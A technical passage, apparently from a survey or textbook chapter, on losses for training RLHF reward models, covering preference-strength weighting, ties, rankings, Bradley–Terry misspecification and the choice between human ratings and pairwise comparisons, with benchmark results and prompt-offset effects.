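The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, assumes that the strength of a preference can be converted into score points. If a response is labeled "much better", the loss stays high until that response scores about three points above the other. The data provide no reason to choose three points rather than two or six. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models grew.

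The scaled loss, from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, assumes only that clear preferences deserve more weight, and nothing about the size of the gap. Multiplying a pair's loss by 3 is equivalent to including the pair three times in the dataset. This weighting can still change which response wins when raters disagree. If two raters find A slightly better and a third finds B much better, B gets the higher score because it has three of the five weighted votes, even though most raters chose A. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the raters' preference strengths for each pair before training.

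Using soft labels to encode preference strength assumes that annotators agree more when the preference is stronger. A target of 0.65 for "slightly better" means that 35 percent of judgments should go the other way. But if two answers are identical except for one typo, nearly everyone will choose the clean one and call it only slightly better.

Soft labels have a firmer basis when they come from counting votes. If seven of ten raters choose A, *p* is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook that covers preference training for image generators, explains that the loss is then the cross-entropy between the raters' split and the model's prediction. Even a perfect prediction leaves a loss of 0.61 on this pair, because the raters disagree.

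*Beyond Binary Preferences* argues that none of the three variants comes from a model of how people choose a label such as "slightly better", so developers have to pick the numbers by hand. It instead proposes applying the thresholds of ordinal regression to the gap between two scores. Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. At a gap of 1.2, the model gives "much better" a probability of 0.14, "better" 0.28, "slightly better" 0.24, a tie 0.18, and the labels that favour the other response 0.15 in total.

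The loss for the label "much better" is −log 0.142, or 1.95, the same as the margin loss. The two losses are equal for the top label whenever the top threshold equals the margin, but they differ for weaker labels. If a rater says "slightly better" and the gap is 6, the margin loss is close to zero, while the ordinal loss is high because the ordinal model assigns most of the probability to "much better" at that gap. The ordinal model also learns its thresholds from the data. It still requires choosing between logistic and normal noise, the same choice that separates Bradley–Terry from Thurstone.

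### Ties

The plain loss cannot represent a rater's judgment that two responses are equally good. One option is to forbid ties. Wang and colleagues made raters choose unless both responses were too bad to compare, to get them to look harder for differences. They then dropped the 22 percent of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Dropping these samples removes unreliable labels, but also the evidence that some responses deserve nearly equal scores.

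A soft label of 0.5 keeps that evidence. Its loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so it pulls them together. A fuller treatment is the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, which Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied to reward models. It adds a parameter θ, at least 1, for how readily raters declare a tie:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)$$

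With θ at 2 and a gap of 1.2, A wins with probability 0.62, B wins with probability 0.13 and the rater declares a tie with probability 0.25. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Liu and colleagues used this model to work out what a forced choice does to the scores. Assume that raters who see a tie flip a coin. A's share of the wins is then 0.62 plus half of 0.25, or 0.75, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns this into a gap of 1.08 instead of 1.2. In general, if Δ* is the true gap, the fitted gap is

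$$\hat\Delta=\Delta^*+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta^*}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta^*}}$$

The correction always moves the gap towards zero without changing the order, and the effect is larger when ties are more common. Small gaps shrink by 11 percent if equally good responses tie a third of the time (θ = 2), and by 44 percent if they tie two thirds of the time (θ = 5).

The coin-flip assumption probably overstates the damage. In *HelpSteer2*, annotators often agreed on which of two equally rated responses was better, so a forced choice can reveal real preferences. Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties and tested their method on ties labelled by language models.

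### Rankings of more than two responses

Raters can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert notes that pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, so the reward model overfits if they are shuffled into the dataset. The InstructGPT team instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

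The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability for the whole ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For *K* responses with scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>K</sub>*, listed from best to worst,

$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

With scores of 2.2, 1.0 and 0, the first response ranks first with probability 0.71, and the second beats the third with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.52 and a loss of 0.66. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives a slightly lower 0.51, because independent comparisons can contradict one another, which a ranking rules out. For two responses, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert reports that the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used this ranking loss.

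### What the loss recovers when the model is wrong

Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. Real raters may not follow this rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the plain loss does in that case. Let ω(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*) be the true probability that a comparison of *y* and *y*′ goes to *y*. With unlimited data, the loss is

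$$L(r)=C+Z\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

*C* and *Z* do not depend on the scores. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one, and the average weights each pair by how often raters compared it. Minimising the loss gives the closest Bradley–Terry fit to the raters' preferences, with the most accurate predictions for the pairs they compared most. The fit is exact if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

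For a single pair, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the true probability. If the scores can vary freely, the gradients for each response sum to zero at the minimum. Each response's predicted number of wins therefore equals its actual number, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

Suppose A is a short answer, B is a long one, and C is the same as B but with a mistake that raters notice mainly when they see the two side by side. Raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent of the time, and B to C 95 percent of the time. A beats both of the others, but if raters compare all three pairs equally often, B wins more comparisons in total, and the fitted scores are 1.35 for B, 1.13 for A and 0 for C. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A gets the highest score, with 1.40 to B's 1.08, even though the raters' preferences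 haven't changed.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the general result on artificial data with known true scores. They altered the preferences so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them, without changing which one fit best. With either set of preferences, the fitted scores approached the same target as the data grew from 128 to about 131,000 comparisons. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences, but only to 6.6 points on the altered ones.

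They also give an exact condition for when a Bradley–Terry model can match the preferences. A perfect fit exists if and only if there is a positive function *h* such that, for any two responses A and B that raters compare,

$$\frac{\omega(A\succ B\mid x)}{\omega(B\succ A\mid x)}=\frac{h(x,A)}{h(x,B)}$$

The left side is the odds that A beats B. These odds have to equal the ratio of two numbers, one for each response, and a response's score is the logarithm of its number. In the example above, the odds that A beats B are 1.5 and the odds that B beats C are 19, so the odds that A beats C would have to be 1.5 × 19 = 28.5, but they are only 1.5.

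One way to satisfy the condition is to draw winners and losers independently for each prompt, from distributions *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub>. The score then has a simple form:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

A response that makes up 30 percent of winners and 10 percent of losers scores log 3, or 1.10. One that makes up 10 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers scores −0.69. With a gap of 1.79, the first should beat the second six times out of seven. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, because other data can produce the same preference probabilities.

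Developers can arrange independence by taking the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. But the formula shows that the score then rises with anything more common in the strong model's text, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. Pukdee and colleagues warn that a Bradley–Terry model may not fit when someone edits a bad response to make the good one, because the winner then depends on the loser.

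*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that the exact probabilities matter little, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and proposes replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary binary classifier. The argument is good when the reward model is used for best-of-*n* selection, but weaker when it is used for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also depends on the gaps between scores.

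### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, the fitted scores also contain estimation error. A pair keeps its correct order as long as the error in the gap between its two scores is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. This margin is a property of the true scores, unlike the number *m* in the margin loss. In a test on artificial data, they spaced the true scores evenly, which kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. The reward model then ranked more pairs correctly, especially when it was trained on few comparisons.

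The size of the error depends partly on which responses raters compare. If they compare A with B and C with D, but never a response from one pair with a response from the other, adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves the loss unchanged. The data cannot determine whether A is better than C. Pukdee and colleagues measure this problem with a number they call connectivity:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

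*f* and *g* are any two score functions the network could learn, and Δ<sub>*f*</sub> and Δ<sub>*g*</sub> are the score gaps they assign to a pair of responses. The value of the formula is determined by the two functions whose gaps differ least on the training pairs relative to how much they differ on the test pairs. A value near zero means two reward models can fit the training data equally well and still rank new responses differently. The bound on estimation error is proportional to 1/λ.

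In the artificial data, connectivity was low when the losing responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, and highest when their quality varied. The team also computed connectivity on real data. They trained one linear head on each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs per dataset and a fixed 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested all four heads on prompts from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
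|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so their pairs provide little information about the general instructions in the test. SHP has smaller gaps but covers the relevant differences better and gives higher accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and the test labels came from another reward model. The gaps in the table are also fitted values, which can be large for reasons unrelated to the raters' preferences.

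### Why score gaps can grow without limit

If nine out of ten raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log 9, or about 2.2. If all ten prefer A, no gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10.

Most pairs get only one label, which has the same effect as ten unanimous ones. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that such data seem to show a preference with probability 1, which Bradley–Terry can match only with an infinite gap between the two scores. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that this target is often wrong, since a response that is only marginally better should win far less than 100 percent of the time.

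The problem affects whole datasets as well as single pairs. If a reward model orders every training pair correctly, each doubling of all its scores doubles every gap and lowers the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that learning thresholds does not help, because the thresholds can grow along with the scores.

Several things limit this growth in practice. The gradient shrinks roughly as *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>, so if an optimiser adjusts one pair's gap with a fixed step size, getting from 0 to 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as getting from 0 to 5. Developers also usually train for a single pass through the data, as Lambert notes, so each pair's gap has few chances to grow. And because one network produces all the scores, widening the gap for one pair narrows it for a similar pair with the opposite label. If the network cannot tell the two pairs apart, they act like conflicting judgments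 of a single pair and produce a finite gap.

A developer can also penalize large scores. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026), which uses Bradley–Terry to rank a language model's candidate answers, subtracts the sum of the squared scores, divided by 2*C*, from the log-likelihood. It sets *C* to 1, so a single comparison between two responses yields a gap of 0.67, or a predicted preference of 66 percent. With *C* at 100, the same comparison yields a gap of 3.9 and a prediction of 98 percent. Changing *C* from 1 to 100 widens the gap but leaves the order the same. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty for the same purpose and proves that the loss is then minimized at a finite gap.

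Without enough regularization, a reward model can score the worse response in a pair far above the better one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a model trained with the plain loss gave some worse responses a lead of up to 20 points, which implies odds of nearly 500 million to one in their favor. Training for eight passes through the data probably contributed. The ordinal version, with a penalty on its thresholds, never gave a worse response a lead of more than 2.5 points, and the average lead in wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of that drop may only reflect a smaller score scale, because a penalty that shrinks the thresholds also tends to shrink the gaps in correctly ranked pairs.

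## Ratings against comparisons on matched data

A developer hiring raters has to choose between ratings and comparisons, or pay for both. Most published reward models are little help with that choice, because those trained on ratings usually also differ from those trained on comparisons in their prompts, responses and raters. A fair test needs both kinds of label on the same responses.

Experiments suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each in their heads and subtracting. If they did, a set of ratings would contain all the comparisons as well as the sizes of the gaps, and ratings would have to win such a test.

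### Errors in scoring and in comparing

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to type a number for every item or to pick the larger item in each pair. The team converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the wrong answers, with a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no true score, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed.

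| Task | Error, comparing (%) | Error, scoring (%) | Median time, comparing (s) | Median time, scoring (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 | 84 | 305 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 | 66 | 134 |
| Relevance of search results | 22 | 27 | 105 | 185 |
| Quality of taglines | 29 | 31 | 251 | 342 |
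| Number of spelling mistakes | 40 | 46 | 144 | 525 |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task. For city distances, the comparisons derived from scores were right only slightly more often than chance. Comparing was also faster, though partly because people make one choice per pair instead of giving two numbers.

Few people have a scale in mind for the frequency of a piano note. A helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, with a written description of each level, is easier to use, so comparing probably has a smaller advantage over rating for helpfulness. Of the seven tasks, judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is the closest to judging a chatbot's answers, and it had the smallest difference in errors between the two methods.

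### How much less noise is enough

A comparison can be more accurate than a rating and still be less useful, because it gives only one of two answers. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off for *n* judgments spread evenly over *d* items. They modelled a rating as the item's true score plus normal noise with variance σ<sub>c</sub>². A comparison reports only whether the true gap plus noise, with variance σ<sub>o</sub>², is positive, as in Thurstone's model. They then asked how large the average squared error per item is for the best possible estimator in the worst case. For ratings it is

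$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

and for comparisons it lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\;\le\;\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n},\qquad \kappa=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\Big)\Big(1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\Big)\Big)$$

*B* is the largest size a true score can have. Once *n* is large enough for the theorem to apply, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, so collecting more judgments of the same kind does not change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also concludes that the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the scores.

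The theorem's bounds are too far apart to show where the threshold is. With *B* and σ<sub>o</sub> both equal to 1, the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. A calculation for a single pair is more informative. Suppose the difference between two ratings is as noisy as a comparison of the same two responses. If the responses are equally good, the comparison provides 2/π, or 64 percent, as much information about the gap in quality as the two ratings do. If the gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the share falls to 13 percent, and at three times it is 1.5 percent. By then almost everyone picks the better response, so the votes hardly change if the gap grows further. Comparisons are therefore most useful between responses of similar quality.

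The workers' answers fit this account. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. For city distances, where scoring had been far noisier, the comparisons gave about half the squared error of the scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the error rates had been close, the scores did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). The comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks they analysed this way.

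One recommendation is to collect a few judgments in each format on items with known answers, measure the noise, and then choose a format. Helpfulness has no known answers, so developers have to look at how well raters agree instead.

### Agreement between raters

Kreutzer and colleagues, whose standardised translation ratings appeared earlier, also collected comparisons. They started with 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks, choosing pairs with similar lengths but different quality. The original 16 students rated the translations one at a time, and a separate group of 14 compared the two translations in each pair. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.24 for comparisons, about the same as for raw ratings (0.23) and below standardised ones (0.28). Comparisons can't be standardised because they have no personal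 scale to correct.

The students also judged some items twice. Their average agreement with themselves was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for ratings, but with so few raters the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). They found comparing only slightly easier than rating (5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease). Many had trouble with pairs of similar or similarly bad translations, where each rater has to decide which error matters more.

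The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated each of two responses, then recorded which they preferred, how strongly, and why. Agreement between raters on the raw preferences, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then filtered the preferences much as they had filtered the ratings, which removed 10 percent of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Kappa for the final helpfulness ratings was 0.791.

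That is weak evidence that comparing is more reliable than rating. The helpfulness ratings had reached 0.706 before their final filter, well above the figure for the raw preferences. Removing pairs near the middle of a scale also raises kappa automatically, because the remaining labels are further apart.

The two kinds of label matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Both leaned slightly towards the response shown second. But the annotators compared the responses just after rating them, and probably tried to be consistent. Even so, they agreed on a winner in nearly half of the pairs with equal ratings.

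When different people give the ratings and the comparisons, the two agree much less often. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 people rate responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same responses in pairs. The ratings, once converted into wins and ties, matched the direct comparisons in only 40.6 percent of 500 pairs. Unrelated labels with the same shares of wins and ties would have matched in 33 percent.

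The disagreement rate of roughly 60 percent overstates the conflict between ratings and comparisons, because most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2 percent of pairs, though that is still a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, which was high even within one format.

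The study's other rater, the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave both ratings and comparisons, which agreed in 42 percent of pairs. Many of its ties arose because the procedure recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice after the responses swapped places. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings with both responses in view. These conflicted with the separate ratings in 58 percent of pairs, so seeing the alternative seems to change the judgment even when the rater still gives a number. This may be one reason the *HelpSteer2* labels agree so well, since its annotators saw both responses before they finished.

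### Reward models trained on each

Kreutzer and colleagues fitted one small network to the ratings by squared error and another to the comparisons by the pairwise loss. Because they had few human judgments, they added 90,000 translations with automatic scores to the training data. They then tested the networks on 1,314 new translations by correlating each network's scores with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a reference version. A good reward model's scores should have a strong negative correlation with the number of edits. The correlation was −0.22 for the network trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

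Reinforcement learning with the ratings model raised a translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, while the comparisons model raised it to 27.8. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The team also repeated the experiment with noise-free labels computed from the references, and the correlations were −0.26 for ratings and −0.13 for comparisons. Human inconsistency therefore doesn't explain why the comparisons model did worse. A more likely cause is that 800 translations provide 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons.

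Wang and colleagues ran the most closely matched test so far at the scale of a modern language model. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the *HelpSteer2* ratings alone, on the preferences alone, and on one followed by the other, then tested each version on RewardBench. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the accuracies in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat questions where both responses are fairly good, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code).

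| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
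| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Regression on helpfulness beat the plain pairwise loss by 1.5 points. The scaled loss, which gives more weight to strong preferences, cut that gap to 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators expressed. This seems right for their data, although the match was not exact. The filters left 7,118 pairs for pairwise training, while the ratings covered about 10,700 pairs of responses. The scaled loss thus came close to regression with a third fewer pairs, though the missing pairs were those where raters had no clear preference or disagreed strongly.

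In early experiments, converting ratings into comparisons gave relatively poor Bradley–Terry models. A developer who wants to use a pairwise loss should therefore ask raters to compare responses directly.

Ahrabian and colleagues used the same two datasets with their 40 smaller models and got a much more lopsided result. Regression won for 37 of the 40, with an average RewardBench score of 75.6 against 62.6 for Bradley–Terry. However, the two procedures differed in several ways besides the format of the labels:

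- The regression models learned from five attribute ratings per response, the Bradley–Terry models from one choice per pair.
- The regression models trained for two passes through the data and the Bradley–Terry models for one. In batches of 64, this comes to more than 600 updates against about 106, the first 20 of them at a reduced learning rate.
- To turn five outputs into one score, the team searched for the weights that best predicted a validation set of human comparisons. The regression models therefore benefited from both kinds of label.

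Some of the Bradley–Terry models seem to have barely learned the task. Falcon3-7B got 96.6 percent of the ordinary chat questions right after regression training but only 50.6 percent after pairwise training, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ahrabian and colleagues mention more overfitting and instability with the pairwise loss.

Their scores do not support their claim that the gap is much smaller for strong models, although such a pattern would fit the near-tie that Wang and colleagues found with 70 billion parameters. The gap averages 16.3 points for the 21 models with more than 6 billion parameters and 9.5 points for the 19 smaller ones. Gemma 2 9B, one of their two examples of a strong model, has a gap of 15.8 points, above the overall average. The study is good evidence that pairwise training on a few thousand pairs can easily go wrong, but it is little evidence about which labels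 contain more information.

### Starting pairwise training from a regression model

The best result in the table above came from using both kinds of label in sequence. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on preferences with the scaled loss. The resulting model scored 93.7, compared with 93.0 for training on the ratings alone and 92.7 for training with the scaled loss alone.

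One reason this order might help is that a new reward head starts with arbitrary weights, so the first pairwise updates go partly into finding any useful direction in the network's vectors. A head that already predicts helpfulness gives those updates a better starting point. This fits the results, in which all three pairwise losses did 1.0 to 1.5 points better when training started from the regression model than when it started from scratch.

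The preferences also add information that the ratings lack. If two responses are both rated 3, squared error pushes their scores toward the same value, even if every rater preferred the first one. The second stage can then teach the model to score the first one higher. Wang and colleagues compare this sequence to the usual training of chatbots, in which a model first imitates good answers and then learns from preferences.

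Only the loss that weighted examples by preference strength improved on the regression model, and by just 0.7 points, from 93.0 to 93.7. Continuing with the plain loss lowered the score to 92.7, and the margin loss left it at 93.0, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. A final step, ExPO, extended the change in model weights between the two stages by about half, raising the score to 94.1.

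How developers use a reward model can matter far more than a one-point difference on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B against this final reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Before this training, the model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. PPO raised the score to 58.6, and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without a learned critic, raised it to 85.0.

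### What the benchmarks can detect

Differences of a few tenths of a point on RewardBench mean very little. The benchmark has 2,985 questions, and the score of a model that is right 93 percent of the time would vary by about half a point between samples of that size. This variation is larger than the difference between the best regression model and the best pairwise model trained from scratch.

Some of the benchmark's labels also come from a language model. On the harder chat questions, the combined model of Wang and colleagues scored 85.7, while a rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 91.4. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts labelled by people, but the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, perhaps because its training data included GPT-4 judgments. The labels are not necessarily wrong, though. When Ahrabian and colleagues had people check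 50 of the questions that their best models missed most often, the majority agreed with the benchmark on 98 percent of them.

The form of the test can also favour one kind of training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People compared the chosen answers with those of a stronger model, DaVinci-003. Answers picked at random won 33.9 percent of the time, those picked by the ratings model 39.2 percent, and those picked by the comparisons model 45.1 percent. When people rated each answer separately, the ratings model improved on random picking by 5 points and the comparisons model by 4.3, so the comparisons model no longer led. RewardBench tests comparisons, which makes regression's strong result on it more impressive.

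A reward model's benchmark accuracy helps predict how people will judge the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures of reward models with human preferences for the finished policies. Plain accuracy was among the best predictors, and the benchmark's results had a correlation of 0.77 with those preferences.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that leaves more room for differences to show. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25 percent right instead of 50. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original *RewardBench*. The best model at publication averaged 84.1 but got only 66.3 percent right on precise instructions, such as avoiding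 a certain letter.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models and found that more than one pass through the data can help, contrary to the usual advice. This strengthens the suspicion that one pass was too little training for many of the Bradley–Terry models in the 40-model study. Their benchmark predicted the results of best-of-*n* selection well. A high score did not guarantee good results in reinforcement learning, where performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

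One of its six domains, Ties, is relevant to the choice between ratings and comparisons. It contains 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gaps among the right ones. If a model gives "red" 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5, it ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but a policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

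A rater can show that "red" and "green" are equally good answers by giving both a 4. Comparison data loses this information if raters have to choose or if developers discard ties, as Wang and colleagues did. Models trained on ratings may therefore have an advantage on questions with equally good answers, which the original RewardBench could not detect. Both benchmarks only compare responses to the same prompt, so neither tests whether a score means the same thing across prompts.

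## Comparing scores between different prompts

A reward model can rank the responses to every prompt correctly and still mislead a developer who compares responses to different prompts. The cause is the prompt offset, the constant *c*(*x*) that pairwise training leaves undetermined for each prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

When a reward model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that developers should not directly compare its scores across prompts. Adding a suitable constant to every score for one prompt would reverse the ranking of any two responses to different prompts without changing the loss.

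### How squared error ties down the offset

Suppose one prompt has *n* responses with scores *r<sub>j</sub>* and ratings *h<sub>j</sub>*. Write *e<sub>j</sub>* = *r<sub>j</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>* for the errors, and use a bar for an average over the *n* responses. Splitting each error into the average error and a deviation from it gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-h_j)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

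The cross term vanishes because the deviations sum to zero. The first term on the right measures errors in the gaps between responses to the prompt. For two responses, it equals a quarter of the squared difference between the score gap and the rating gap. An offset changes every error equally, so it does not affect this term. The second term measures the difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. It is zero only when the two are equal, so squared error is lowest when the offset makes the mean score match the mean rating.

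In the following example, a reward model gives the two responses to prompt A the same two scores as the two responses to prompt B, although raters liked the responses to A much better.

| Response | Rating | Score | Score after adding 3 for prompt A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A, second | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B, first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each prompt, the scores have the right order and the right gap. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.313 for each pair, whether or not 3 is added to both of prompt A's scores. But a developer who keeps the two responses with the highest original scores gets ones rated 4 and 1, instead of the best two, rated 4 and 3. Squared error does include this offset. For prompt A, the within-prompt term is 0 but the mean term is (0.5 − 3.5)² = 9, and adding 3 to both scores reduces the mean term to 0.

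This only helps if ratings are comparable between prompts. A rater might give a 4 to the best possible answer to an unanswerable question, or might score two responses mainly by comparing them with each other. According to *Poolwise*, about 26 percent of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, but the share is close to zero in its successor, *HelpSteer2*. This may be because *HelpSteer2* annotators rated two responses to a prompt in succession, while a different person rated each HelpSteer response. However, the responses in the two datasets also come from different sources, so the cause is uncertain.

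### Which uses depend on the offset

| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* selection | None |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | None |
| Policy training that subtracts each prompt's mean score | None |
| Policy training with a learned critic | Distorts updates until the critic adjusts |
| Choosing which language model should answer a prompt | None, if one reward model scores them all |
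| Keeping the top share of responses from many prompts | Changes which responses remain |
| Accepting responses above a fixed threshold | Changes which responses pass |
| Comparing policies tested on different prompts | Can change the ranking |

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the offset does not affect the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, *e*<sup>*c*(*x*)/β</sup>, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Group relative policy optimisation also removes the offset, by subtracting the group's mean score from each response's score.

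PPO instead subtracts a critic's prediction from each response's score to get its advantage. If two responses score 1 and 0 and the critic predicts 0.5, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 5 to both scores changes the advantages to 5.5 and 4.5, so PPO makes both responses more likely, including the worse one. The problem disappears once the critic learns to predict 5.5. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates from two reward models that express identical preferences, and they consider this one source of its instability.

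Offsets also matter when developers combine several reward models to reduce errors. If they take the lowest score, and one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', that model always sets the result and the other models have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. The penalty pulls every pair's average towards zero, which makes different reward models comparable on one prompt. Scores still can't be compared between prompts. In the example above, the penalty would push both prompts' scores towards 0.5 and −0.5, and filtering by score would lead to the same mistake.

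*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, before developers apply a threshold to Bradley–Terry scores to block unsafe responses or decide when to call another model. But a layer that applies the same increasing curve to every score keeps all responses in the same order, so it cannot correct an offset between prompts. To do that, it would also need information about the prompt.

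### Offsets in practice

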